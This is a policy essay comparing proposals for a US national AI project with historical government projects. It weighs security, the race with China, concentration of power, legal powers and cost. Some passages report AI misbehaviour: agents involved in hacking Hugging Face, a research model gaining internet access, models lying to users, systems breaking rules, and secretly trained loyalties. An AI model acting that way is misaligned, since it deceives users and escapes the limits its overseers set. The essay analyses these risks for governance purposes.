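Kwon and Jensen want a second Manhattan Project, but they think AI needs a large network of firms more than it needs secluded scientists. In their plan, the Army speeds up contracts and sends Reserve and National Guard units for short periods to help build data centers and power plants. New teams of counterintelligence agents, cyber specialists and data scientists help companies understand how foreign spies operate. The companies keep their models and customers. Like the U.S.-China Commission's 2024 recommendation,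 the plan is named after a government project but proposes a public-private partnership.

### Scarce chips and copied weights

The bomb's fuel was the hardest part to get, and making it took enormous plants. A government that controls uranium and plutonium controls who can build a bomb. Stealing plutonium leaves the owner with less of it, but a model's weights are a file that a thief can copy without changing the original, and the owner may never notice.

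The nuclear comparison works better before a model is trained than after. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and that even a campus a fifth of that size uses as much electricity as 170,000 homes. Such a campus is hard to hide. Hatz describes several proposals to control advanced chips the way governments control the material for nuclear bombs. These controls could limit who trains the largest models and who can run them for millions of users. They would do much less to stop someone from using a stolen copy, because a small group needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train one.

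Secrecy protected the Manhattan Project less than people tend to remember. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, after studying Soviet spying on the project, rejected the idea of leaving AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. He argued that even with Los Alamos-level security, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a secure government project partly to gain that time. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that secrecy can make an organization deliberate badly.

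Commercial AI falls between the Manhattan Project and Apollo in how secret it is. Anyone can use the model, but only the company holds the weights. A state project could do the same, so wide use doesn't by itself rule out such a project. The Manhattan Project's secrecy toward Congress and the public would be much harder to repeat, because people would notice if a military program took away the products they use every day.

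### Who commands

The best way to defend the historical models is to grant most of these differences and argue that the Manhattan Project shows how a state can mobilize a country's resources and put someone in charge, whatever the technology. Levin and Maas say that a modern version with massive funding and strategic urgency could secretly support private companies and spread the work across the country instead of gathering scientists at a remote site. Kwon and Jensen similarly value the Army's role in bringing construction, security and industry together.

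This reply answers some objections. A commander need not care that models are digital or that the companies already exist, and Groves ran the Manhattan Project well enough without understanding all the physics. Governments may also come to see AI as urgent. Martin and Halina thought in 2019 that no concern about AI compared with the fear of a Nazi bomb, but Levin and Maas warned that governments' attitudes could change suddenly once they believed that funding could produce AGI within a few years.

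The reply is weaker on money and customers, which gave Groves much of his authority. He paid the contractors, the government was the only buyer, and he controlled the supply of scarce materials. The war and the project's secrecy also kept most critics away. A president could put someone in charge of AI tomorrow, but that person would have few of those advantages. Orders under existing law can stop a product, as the Fable 5 order did, or give a customer priority for chips, but they are poorly suited to deciding which of three research methods deserves another year. For that kind of command, the state would need a large budget of its own or a new law letting officials direct work that others pay for.

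The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and some members of Congress want to limit the power for a first strike. Gibbons sees a similar danger in AI, where one company head can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The nuclear comparison is helpful as a warning, but it gives little support to a government takeover, because moving the decision from a chief executive to a president would still leave it with one person.

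### After the launch

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are least useful as models for maintenance. The Manhattan Project had fulfilled its mission when Japan surrendered, and an Apollo mission ended when the crew came home, but much of the work on a frontier AI model starts when it is released. Millions of people try new requests, some look for ways around the safeguards, and the company has to find and fix the failures while the model is in use.

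The projects did include some maintenance. Technicians still inspect nuclear weapons and replace their aging parts, but few people ever get near a stored weapon, whereas the public uses AI models directly. Apollo came closer to daily supervision. Controllers on the ground watched every flight, and when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, they worked out how to keep the crew alive with the equipment on board. However, every flight lasted less than two weeks, and the Congressional Research Service puts flight operations at $1.6 billion, about 8% of Apollo's cost.

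Funding for both projects also fell as quickly as it had risen. An AI project that followed this pattern would lose its money and people just as its product came into wide use. The whole nuclear arms race is a better guide to the cost of a lasting commitment than the Manhattan Project, which accounts for less than half a percent of the $5.5 trillion arms race total that Tooze mentions. Much of the rest bought new weapons and the missiles and aircraft to carry them, so only part of it was upkeep.

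Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. Private companies built it piece by piece, people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Operators also have to keep supply and demand in balance all day. But unlike frontier AI, electricity doesn't improve every few months or behave in ways its producers failed to predict.

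The licensed private reactors that came after the Manhattan Project are a useful precedent for AI. A deployed AI model is more like a working reactor than a stored bomb, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating plant. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Reactor inspectors, however, can check a plant against a design that seldom changes, whereas AI inspectors would have to learn a new model several times a year.

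### Lessons for a partnership

NASA's practice of keeping its own engineers fits frontier AI well. Without engineers of its own, the government would have had to take Anthropic's word that Fable 5's new safeguards worked. Groves's decision to pay for several methods at once also makes sense for AI safety, where nobody knows which approach will work. A partnership can do this more easily than a merged project, because the labs already differ. The Army's role in guarding sites and hunting spies also suits a partnership, since companies can't do that work well alone.

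Other lessons don't fit frontier AI under either a partnership or a government project. For example, a milestone contract pays for finished results, but keeping a model safe is ongoing work. NASA's later contracts for supply flights are a better pattern than its payments for developing the spacecraft, because NASA was buying a service that had to keep working. A similar AI contract could provide a regular fee for monitoring and repairs, with inspections and a deadline for fixing each serious flaw.

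Public money would also give the government less influence than it did in NASA's cargo program. SpaceX was a young company when it joined, whereas Anthropic could afford to give up its Pentagon agreement to keep two restrictions. A partnership would therefore have to rely more on protection and permits than on cash.

Tooze's objection applies especially to a partnership. Officials already have to worry that slowing AI would damage the stock market. If the state also held shares in the labs or guaranteed their loans, it would lose money whenever it ordered a pause.

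## Whether one national project would be safer than several companies

If merging the leading labs into one national project made a disaster much less likely, it would hardly matter that the project bore little resemblance to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The main analysis of whether a merger would reduce the risk is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an institute that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI.

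In their note, Davidson and Hadshar use "centralizing" to mean that only one project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. The government could merge the existing projects or shut down all but the leading one. Strict licensing of several companies doesn't count. Davidson and Hadshar guess that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very unsure of this, but they think nobody should be confident that centralizing would help. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power if a single project were more careful.

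### Rivalry at home

Competing companies have a reason to cut safety work that would delay a release. A single project would have no domestic competitors, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the safety benefit to be smaller than it appears, because teams within the project could still race one another and the government could instead restrain several companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety. Companies look for flaws in their rivals' models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell systems that customers can trust.

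A reader of the post made a stronger argument for fewer projects, comparing building a very capable AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems. One misaligned system could do more damage than an aligned one could undo, since people are easier to kill or extort than to protect. If each project had an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one such system would be 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

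The calculation depends on whether each lab or each training run counts as a draw. One project that trains six models in a row also takes the risk six times, so slowing the training runs may matter more than merging the labs. The risks also aren't fully independent, because the labs use similar methods and a flaw in those methods could affect all of them. Adding another lab would then add less risk than the calculation suggests.

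One of the authors replied that a single responsible lab could also help all the others by finding and sharing a reliable way to align models, or by showing in experiments that ordinary training produces systems that seek power. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors and had seen no sign of a race to the top on safety. When the two returned to the subject in 2025, several companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and many people used them anyway. Both took this as a reason to expect less from consumer pressure. The author had also become more worried about racing, and now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

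Two projects would be a reasonable compromise because they could check each other while limiting the number of risky attempts, but nobody has shown that two is the right number. Apollo is a reason not to expect too much from a merger. NASA had no American competitor, yet it kept to its schedule for more than a year after learning of serious problems at its contractor North American, until the fire of 1967.

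### The race with China

Merging the labs might increase the American lead over China by pooling their chips, and Aschenbrenner hoped to use part of that lead to work on safety. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that bureaucracy and lost innovation could slow the merged project, while China might respond by merging its own labs, stealing more from the United States, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the American project's chip supply. A president who had created the project to beat China would also have trouble explaining why it should slow down.

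Another reader thought a slower project would be good because researchers would have more time to solve alignment. The reader cited nuclear fusion, where supporters of one large reactor design won most of the government funding for about half a century and, in the reader's view, held back other designs. Others in the discussion said fusion was delayed because the materials and electronics it needed didn't exist yet. Even if the reader is right about fusion, bureaucracy would slow safety research too.

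Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* while accepting the assumptions of those who want to race. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have a reason to attack before the project finished unless they could steal its results, in which case they would keep up and the United States would gain little.

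Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack a US project. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The government might try to hide the project, but its data centers and electricity use would make that hard. China might see no need to attack because it expects to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to have time for safety.

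They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a little trust and imperfect inspections would be enough.

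The result depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. A government that expected to control superintelligence might value being its sole owner at more than 10 points. It would then race whatever its rival did, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Katzke and Futerman say doesn't apply. They chose a low number because they believe even the winner could easily lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. People who disagree about those risks will disagree about whether to race, even if they share every other assumption.

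#### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to use sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe a series of escalating measures that starts with spying. A state could then have insiders or hackers covertly spoil a training run, openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data center. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

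*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes the U.S.-China Commission's proposal for an AI Manhattan Project. It argues that satellites could easily see a compound in the desert, and that China would have no reason to wait for the result without interfering. Building the data centers underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It still wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

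The risk that China would attack a national project is a better argument against trying to dominate the world with AI than against government ownership. Hendrycks and colleagues write that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". If China feared superintelligence enough to attack a government laboratory, it would presumably fear the same system at a private company. A national project would still make the American goal more obvious and might put more equipment in one place.

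Attacks may be less likely than this suggests. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks might not stop a large AI program. But leaders might take enormous risks if they saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

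Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. China's public statements and behavior don't obviously suggest that it is, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. Public behavior is weak evidence of what a secretive government intends. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, an American project with the declared aim of winning could push China into a race it hadn't joined.

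Officials in a race may also accept dangers they would otherwise reject. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that an AI race could lead governments to tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI.

### Guarding the weights

The strongest security argument for a national project is RAND's finding that companies may be unable to keep a determined state from stealing model weights without government help, which Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting the weights would take a level of security never seen before. It opens with the secret town of Los Alamos, which is a discouraging precedent because Soviet spies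 got in.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. If so, merging the labs into one national project would bring in their spies, and a spy who had worked at one company might then see the work of all of them. Vetting could remove some of these people, but the government could also vet staff at separate companies.

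RAND's finding supports government help, which labs could receive without merging. Those who want one project reply that several labs are only as secure as the weakest. The reader who used the urn comparison also gave an example with invented numbers. Suppose a foreign state has a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project. With three projects it would have to divide its effort, so suppose its chance of success at each falls to 33%. Its chance of stealing the weights of at least one would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three labs to be as safe as the single project, the chance at each would have to fall to about 21%.

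These figures depend on the three attempts being independent and the labs' models being equally valuable. If the labs share a cloud provider or the same flawed software, one break-in could expose them all, which would change the total risk. One author replied that the government needs each lab to be secure enough, whether or not a single project would be more secure. The author expected the government to be able to bring two to five projects up to level 4 on RAND's scale, and perhaps level 5.

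A single national project would probably attract more serious attacks than several companies would, and sooner, leaving less time to prepare. It might also employ more people. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, a project with 1,000 staff replaces three labs with 100 each, which would give foreign spies more people to try to recruit. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security tends to concentrate the work in one place, where one military strike could do more damage. The government could spread out the data centers, but it would then have more sites to guard.

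Davidson and Hadshar think merging the companies into one project would do more to keep model weights away from terrorists and small states than from China. That seems right, since better defenses would stop many weaker thieves, while China would have the means and a new reason to try harder. The security case for merging is therefore modest, as long as the government is willing to protect several companies.

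### Power over everyone else

Davidson and Hadshar argue that merging the companies into one project would concentrate power in three ways. The project would control more resources and face no American rival with similar technology. It would have less reason to sell its best models widely, so the public would have weaker AI than the project did. It would also be closer to the White House than several companies could be, because a president has limited time for each.

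One danger is a secret loyalty, where someone secretly trains a model to favor a small group of people. If there are several labs, independent experts at rival labs have the skill and a commercial reason to expose a secret loyalty in a competitor's model. In a merged project, the people best able to find it might all work for the person who ordered it. But competition doesn't always help, because a chief executive under pressure could use the race as an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal the loyalty.

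Katzke and Futerman dispute the usual assumption that an American victory would protect democracy. If superintelligence can defeat foreign armies, whoever controls it could also overpower the rest of the country. Rendall and colleagues make the same objection to Aschenbrenner, who wanted a government project partly to prevent a lasting dictatorship. They fear an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home.

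Private control has a similar problem. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, part of the 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, predicts that people will lose control of superintelligent AI if the current race continues. It adds that even if the companies managed to align it, a tiny group, or possibly one person, would control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Barnett and Scher also doubt that having many developers would spread power very far. They expect great economic inequality with or without a merger, and they think someone seeking power could still use extortion or other methods that work from a weaker position. But they accept that having several developers may make a power grab less likely.

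Davidson and Hadshar are right to distinguish today's labs from a merged one, because rivals limit a company whether or not it wants limits, while a government project is limited by rules that its own leaders might change. Competition provides that protection only while the labs have similar capabilities. If one company's AI began improving itself and the company pulled far ahead, the others would no longer limit it much.

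#### Who could stop a dangerous order

The danger might be an order to keep training a model that looks unsafe, or to use a finished one against political opponents. The table shows who could probably stop such an order under the arrangements the United States is most likely to consider.

| Arrangement | Who might give the order | Who could refuse inside | Who could intervene from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
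| Several private companies | A chief executive | The board, or essential staff | The government, by legal order; rivals could expose or counter it |
| Partnership with shared control | A joint board or the president | A company or the state, if each has a veto | Congress, courts and any labs outside the partnership |
| One national project | The president or the project's director | Essential staff | Congress and courts |

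The partnership offers the most opportunities to stop the order, which is why Bostrom's two vetoes are attractive. But a veto helps only if it covers the order, and a company with a say over a model's release may have no say over how the armed forces use a model they already have. Two partners who both profit from the project might also agree to something dangerous.

Staff could stop an order under any of the arrangements, but only while the work depends on them. Congress and the courts would find it hardest to stop one in a secret national project, because they might act too late or never hear of it. They could face the same problem with an unreleased model at a private company, but the government and the company would be separate organizations, each with some reason to expose the other.

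### The companies' record

People who trust the companies can point to OpenAI's pause in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

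OpenAI's 11-day pause, which no federal law required, is evidence that a company can stop for safety while its competitors remain free to continue. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI stopped after its controls had failed, and 11 days is short. The three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example would be much harder for a company with close rivals. Also, no law gave outsiders a say in whether the repairs were good enough.

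Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). A promise that depends on competitors' behavior protects the public least when competition is fiercest. Anthropic's approach does have some logic, since a careful lab that falls far behind loses its influence over the most capable models.

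Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, which is the behavior such safeguards are supposed to catch. They cite investigations by the evaluation group METR and by OpenAI into an incident in which OpenAI's agents were involved in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both reports appeared in August 2026, the month before OpenAI's pause.

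The companies' record supports stronger outside rules, but it doesn't show that a government project would behave better. A national project would no longer face pressure from an American competitor, though it might face the same pressure from China. In the Forethought note, one author thought an ordinary government-led project wouldn't be much better at holding back misaligned models, while a well-designed one under responsible leaders could be far better.

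### Seven ways for a national project to fail

Barnett and Scher consider a US national project quite likely, even though they oppose it. They imagine the government merging the labs or backing one of them, using AI to speed up AI research, and then using the result to gain control over AI development in the rest of the world. They list seven ways in which this could go wrong, in roughly the order the project would meet them:

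1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous capabilities reach terrorists or hostile states.
3. Rivals sabotage the project or go to war over it.
4. Progress stalls because of limits in chips or software.
5. The project builds a misaligned system, possibly because it hurried.
6. Superintelligence fails to bring a decisive advantage, for example because rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
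7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or officials are too afraid of abuse to use it at all.

The project has to avoid all seven failures to reach its goal. Barnett and Scher don't give probabilities, but even if the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, it would have only a 48% chance of avoiding them all. People who fear superintelligence would welcome some of these failures, such as a lack of chips that stalled the project without hurting anyone.

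Two researchers rate the risk from a national project as high for loss of control, war and a lasting bad political order, and low for misuse by terrorists and other malicious people. They rate continued private development with little regulation as high for loss of control and misuse, and medium for the other two. By these ratings, a national project is safer than private development only in preventing misuse, and it makes war and a lasting bad political order more likely. The ratings are judgments by people who want an international halt, so they are only a rough guide to the trade-offs.

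Barnett and Scher see one advantage in centralizing. If the government later decided to stop frontier development, it would have fewer developers to stop, and the project could switch to building the technology that inspectors would need to check other countries. They also suggest that a project might aim at one specific strategic capability, which could require AI that is less intelligent than superintelligence and therefore safer. Both ideas require leaders to give up the original goal, and a director whose budget and importance depended on the race would have strong reasons not to.

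### Safety features for a merged project

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether the government should centralize AI development. She asks how it could limit the damage if it did, and proposes seven features:

1. Technical teams report dangerous capabilities quickly and can dissent without fear of punishment.
2. Staff and leaders can halt training, and the project stops when a model crosses a set limit.
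3. A civilian board of technical experts has legal power to block major decisions.
4. Internal auditors check how the project handles risk, while a separate team estimates the risk itself.
5. A geopolitics division follows rival projects and plans for crises, including theft, war and an attempt to seize power from inside.
6. A research program develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. A plan sets boundaries on how far AI may automate the project's own research.

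The power to halt a training run is the most original part. Any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could stop the run through one designated colleague, who would avoid contact with the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Whoever called the halt would have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within an hour or so. More senior people would have to approve a longer halt, and the board would have the final decision. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where any worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord that stops the production line.

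The president could also order a halt, perhaps because of a diplomatic crisis that the engineers knew nothing about. Restarting would be harder than stopping. Engineers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. They would do this before and after pre-training, before staff use the model, and before it gets access to new systems or data. The board could approve each safety case only by a supermajority.

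This would make a reckless training run much easier to stop than in an ordinary agency. A disloyal employee could use this power to sabotage the project, but only briefly, because a long halt needs senior approval. The larger problem is that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes the project would probably have to pause. A government that had started the project to beat China might then be tempted to weaken the board.

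Her features are also better at stopping an accident than a deliberate abuse of power. The staff's stop cord halts training, so it wouldn't stop a president from using a finished model against opponents. The board could refuse to give the model access to new systems, a power Congress would have written into law. But Davidson and Hadshar hadn't seen a plan that adequately explained what would make a project obey its checks once it had become enormously powerful.

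Most of these safety features don't depend on government ownership. A law could require private labs to let engineers halt work, protect people who report dangers and submit safety cases to an outside board. A single project's main advantage is that it could apply one set of limits without falling behind an American competitor. A regulator that applied the same limits to every American lab would get much of that benefit.

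### Sharing the research instead

*AI 2040* proposes almost the opposite of a merger. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. The world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Each side could destroy the other's computing capacity if the agreement broke down.

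AI Futures Project thinks the winner of the current race would have only a short lead and wouldn't give it up for safety. If every lab knew the same methods, none could gain much by hiding a breakthrough, and outsiders could see when a company was doing something dangerous. Sharing methods would also largely end the theft of research secrets. It would protect against a coup better than a national project would, because no president or chief executive would have the only advanced AI.

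The obvious objection is the urn argument, since dozens of companies at the frontier could mean dozens of chances to build a misaligned system. Public research would also help people whom no treaty binds. The plan answers the first problem with slow, supervised progress, so it depends much more on the agreement than on the number of companies. If the agreement collapsed in, say, 2035, the world would have many capable developers, and secrecy wouldn't slow them down because the research would already be public. The scenario is a recommendation, and its authors don't expect governments to follow it.

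Several proposals fall between the two extremes. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central project might do only pre-training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would spread the benefits more widely while keeping the riskiest work in one place. Several labs could instead continue under a central body that had to approve the training of any much more capable model. The leading lab could also be required to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, which would limit its lead.

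Even Forethought's own publications don't all reach the same conclusion. *AGI and World Government* argues that because the first AGI project could grow into something like a world government, a government-led project is more desirable than a private one, provided that a coalition of democracies runs it under temporary rules and shares the benefits with other countries. Forethought published more work on such a project in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but doesn't currently plan to continue that work.

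Davidson and Hadshar think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A national project with an independent board could well be safer than a group of unregulated companies, and well-regulated companies could be safer than a secret project that answers only to the president. Both good versions need a competent government, so a country that can't regulate its AI companies has little reason to expect that it would run a national project well.

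## Whether a takeover is feasible in law, money and staff

No current law clearly lets the president take over an AI company, but Congress could remove that obstacle with one statute. Money and staff are harder obstacles. OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth about $3.4 trillion, and their researchers could resign as soon as the government took over. The people who make a lab valuable would probably leave if the takeover were hostile.

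### What the Defense Production Act allows

The president's broadest existing power over a lab's work is in Title I of the Defense Production Act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes two powers. A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Agencies use these orders regularly, including for software. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, or allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions of his choosing. Rozenshtein considers these broader powers largely untested.

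How much a lab would have to do depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product. Under the regulations, a company may normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Faster access to the public version of Claude clearly qualifies as an existing product. Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on military use is a close case, because it could be the same model on different terms or a service Anthropic doesn't offer to anyone. Retraining Claude to remove its refusals looks much more like making a new product. Forced retraining could also raise a free speech question that no court has settled, if choosing how a model behaves counts as a kind of editing. An order to hand over the weights would probably meet similar objections, since Anthropic's customers buy the use of a model, not a copy they can retrain.

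None of these powers transfers ownership. The Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse on June 30, 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). Apart from Title I, the Act now mostly provides financial help, such as loans, guaranteed purchases and equipment that the government can install in private plants.

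Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025 Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law that runs out on December 11 then kept it in force, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. President Trump signed that law on September 2, as the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records. The Act has lapsed before. It expired in October 1990, and Congress didn't renew it until August 1991, retroactively, after the United States had fought and won the Gulf War.

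A pending bill would extend the Act to 2031 but let presidents use Title I only after declaring a national emergency or a natural disaster, or during a public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The limit is weaker than it sounds because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority and often do.

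Even legally doubtful powers can be useful as threats. Refusing an order under the Act is a crime, so a company's lawyers would probably tell it to comply under protest and ask a court for quick relief. But the threat failed against Anthropic in February 2026, and by the end of the same week the administration had apparently dropped it in favor of the supply-chain label, Lawfare reported.

### Steel mills and railroads

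On April 8, 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them, now on the government's behalf. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against him. Justice Hugo Black found no statute that authorized the seizure, and held that commanding the armed forces didn't entitle a president to take private property to keep production going. The owners got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

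Lawyers today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes, which put Truman in the weakest position. A president who seized an AI lab might be in the same position, because Congress once granted a power to requisition property and then let it end. The government could reply that letting a power lapse isn't the same as forbidding its use. A judge might be sympathetic to that argument in a real emergency, but it would be a poor legal basis for a project meant to last years.

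One older seizure power is still in force. The selective service law allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for factories that make goods, and a court would have to interpret it very broadly to cover a lab's research.

The U.S. government's control of the railroads during World War I is an example of a lawful takeover. In 1916 Congress authorized the president to take control of transportation systems in wartime. President Woodrow Wilson used that power in December 1917, when freight cars were backing up at the eastern ports that supplied the war in Europe. Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the government paid each railroad a yearly rent based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and it had to give up control within 21 months of the peace treaty. It pooled freight cars, raised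 wages and rates, and lost roughly $1.1 billion. Railroad unions wanted public ownership to continue, but Congress refused, and the companies got their lines back on March 1, 1920.

A takeover can therefore end on schedule if Congress legislates its end in advance. But a railroad is much easier to return than an AI lab. After 26 months the track was still there, and no rival had made it obsolete. Unless the government kept up the pace of research, an AI lab's best model would be several generations old after the same time, and its customers would have moved to competitors.

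Congress would have to settle several questions that did not arise when it wrote the railroad laws. It would have to decide who may copy the weights during federal control, whether the government keeps its copies afterward, and what happens to the lab's contracts with cloud providers and foreign customers. It would also have to exempt researchers from federal pay limits and name the official who approves training and release.

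### What a lab would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for seized property, which courts usually take to mean fair market value. This is an obstacle to Ackerman's plan to confiscate the labs without paying. Even a temporary takeover can be expensive. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owner for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. An AI lab's users can switch to a rival quickly, so the government could owe more for lost customers than for the use of the lab.

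According to reports in September, OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic hoped to sell shares at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, based on its leaked prospectus. The eventual market prices could be quite different. At these valuations, 51% of OpenAI would cost $714 billion and 51% of Anthropic about $1.02 trillion. Buying both companies outright would cost $3.4 trillion, roughly a tenth of a year's GDP. Owners who sell voluntarily usually want more than the market price, and a 30% premium would raise the total to $4.4 trillion.

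Borrowing $3.4 trillion at 4% would cost $136 billion a year in interest, about what a peak year of the Manhattan Project would cost at the same share of today's economy. The government would own two valuable companies in return, but it would also take on their bills for computing capacity. The Defense Production Act couldn't fund the purchase, because the Pentagon's total request under the Act for fiscal year 2027 is about $30.4 billion, enough to buy less than 1% of the two companies.

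Waiting has made a purchase more expensive. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February. The prospectus figure is more than five times that. A crash would lower the price. In September 2008 the government received a 79.9% stake in the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion rescue loan. A failing lab might accept similar terms, but the government might no longer want to own it.

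Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have no market price of their own. In 2024 Cheng and Katzke thought it implausible for the government to buy whole technology companies, several of which were already worth more than $1 trillion. They considered taking only the labs more realistic, but the parent companies had built their long-term plans around AI. DeepMind trains its models on Google's chips in Google's data centers, and Google uses those models in its search engine and office software. Officials would have to decide which engineers, chips and code belonged to the lab, then pay for the damage to the rest of the company. If losing its lab cut the value of a $3 trillion parent by 10%, the payment for that damage alone would be $300 billion. Buying control through the stock market wouldn't work, because the founders of Google and Meta hold shares with extra votes.

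Cheng and Katzke also expected fierce resistance from shareholders and thought a takeover would require a huge change in American politics, which has favored private provision since the 1980s. Trump's interest in equity stakes suggests that the ideological barrier is lower than they assumed, but the prices have risen since they wrote.

Cheaper arrangements bring narrower rights:

| Arrangement | Likely cost | What the state gets | What it still lacks |
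|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling stake | About $714 billion for OpenAI, $1 trillion for Anthropic | Power to choose the board, and a share of profits | Any hold on the staff; freedom to ignore other shareholders |
| License to the weights | No public price; negotiated model by model | A copy it can run and adapt on its own computers | The next model, unless the contract covers it |
| Service contract | Up to $200 million over two years in the Pentagon's 2025 deal with Anthropic | Use of the model on agreed terms | Control over training, release or other customers |

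The controlling stake in Anthropic would cost about 5,000 times as much as the Pentagon's contract. The price of a license would fall somewhere between the two. The company could keep selling the model, so the state wouldn't have to pay for the whole business, but the company would want a lot of money for the risk that a government copy leaks. A license is by far the best value for a state that mainly fears losing access to a model it depends on. It wouldn't help a state that wants to stop a dangerous training run, because the lab could start the run without the state's permission.

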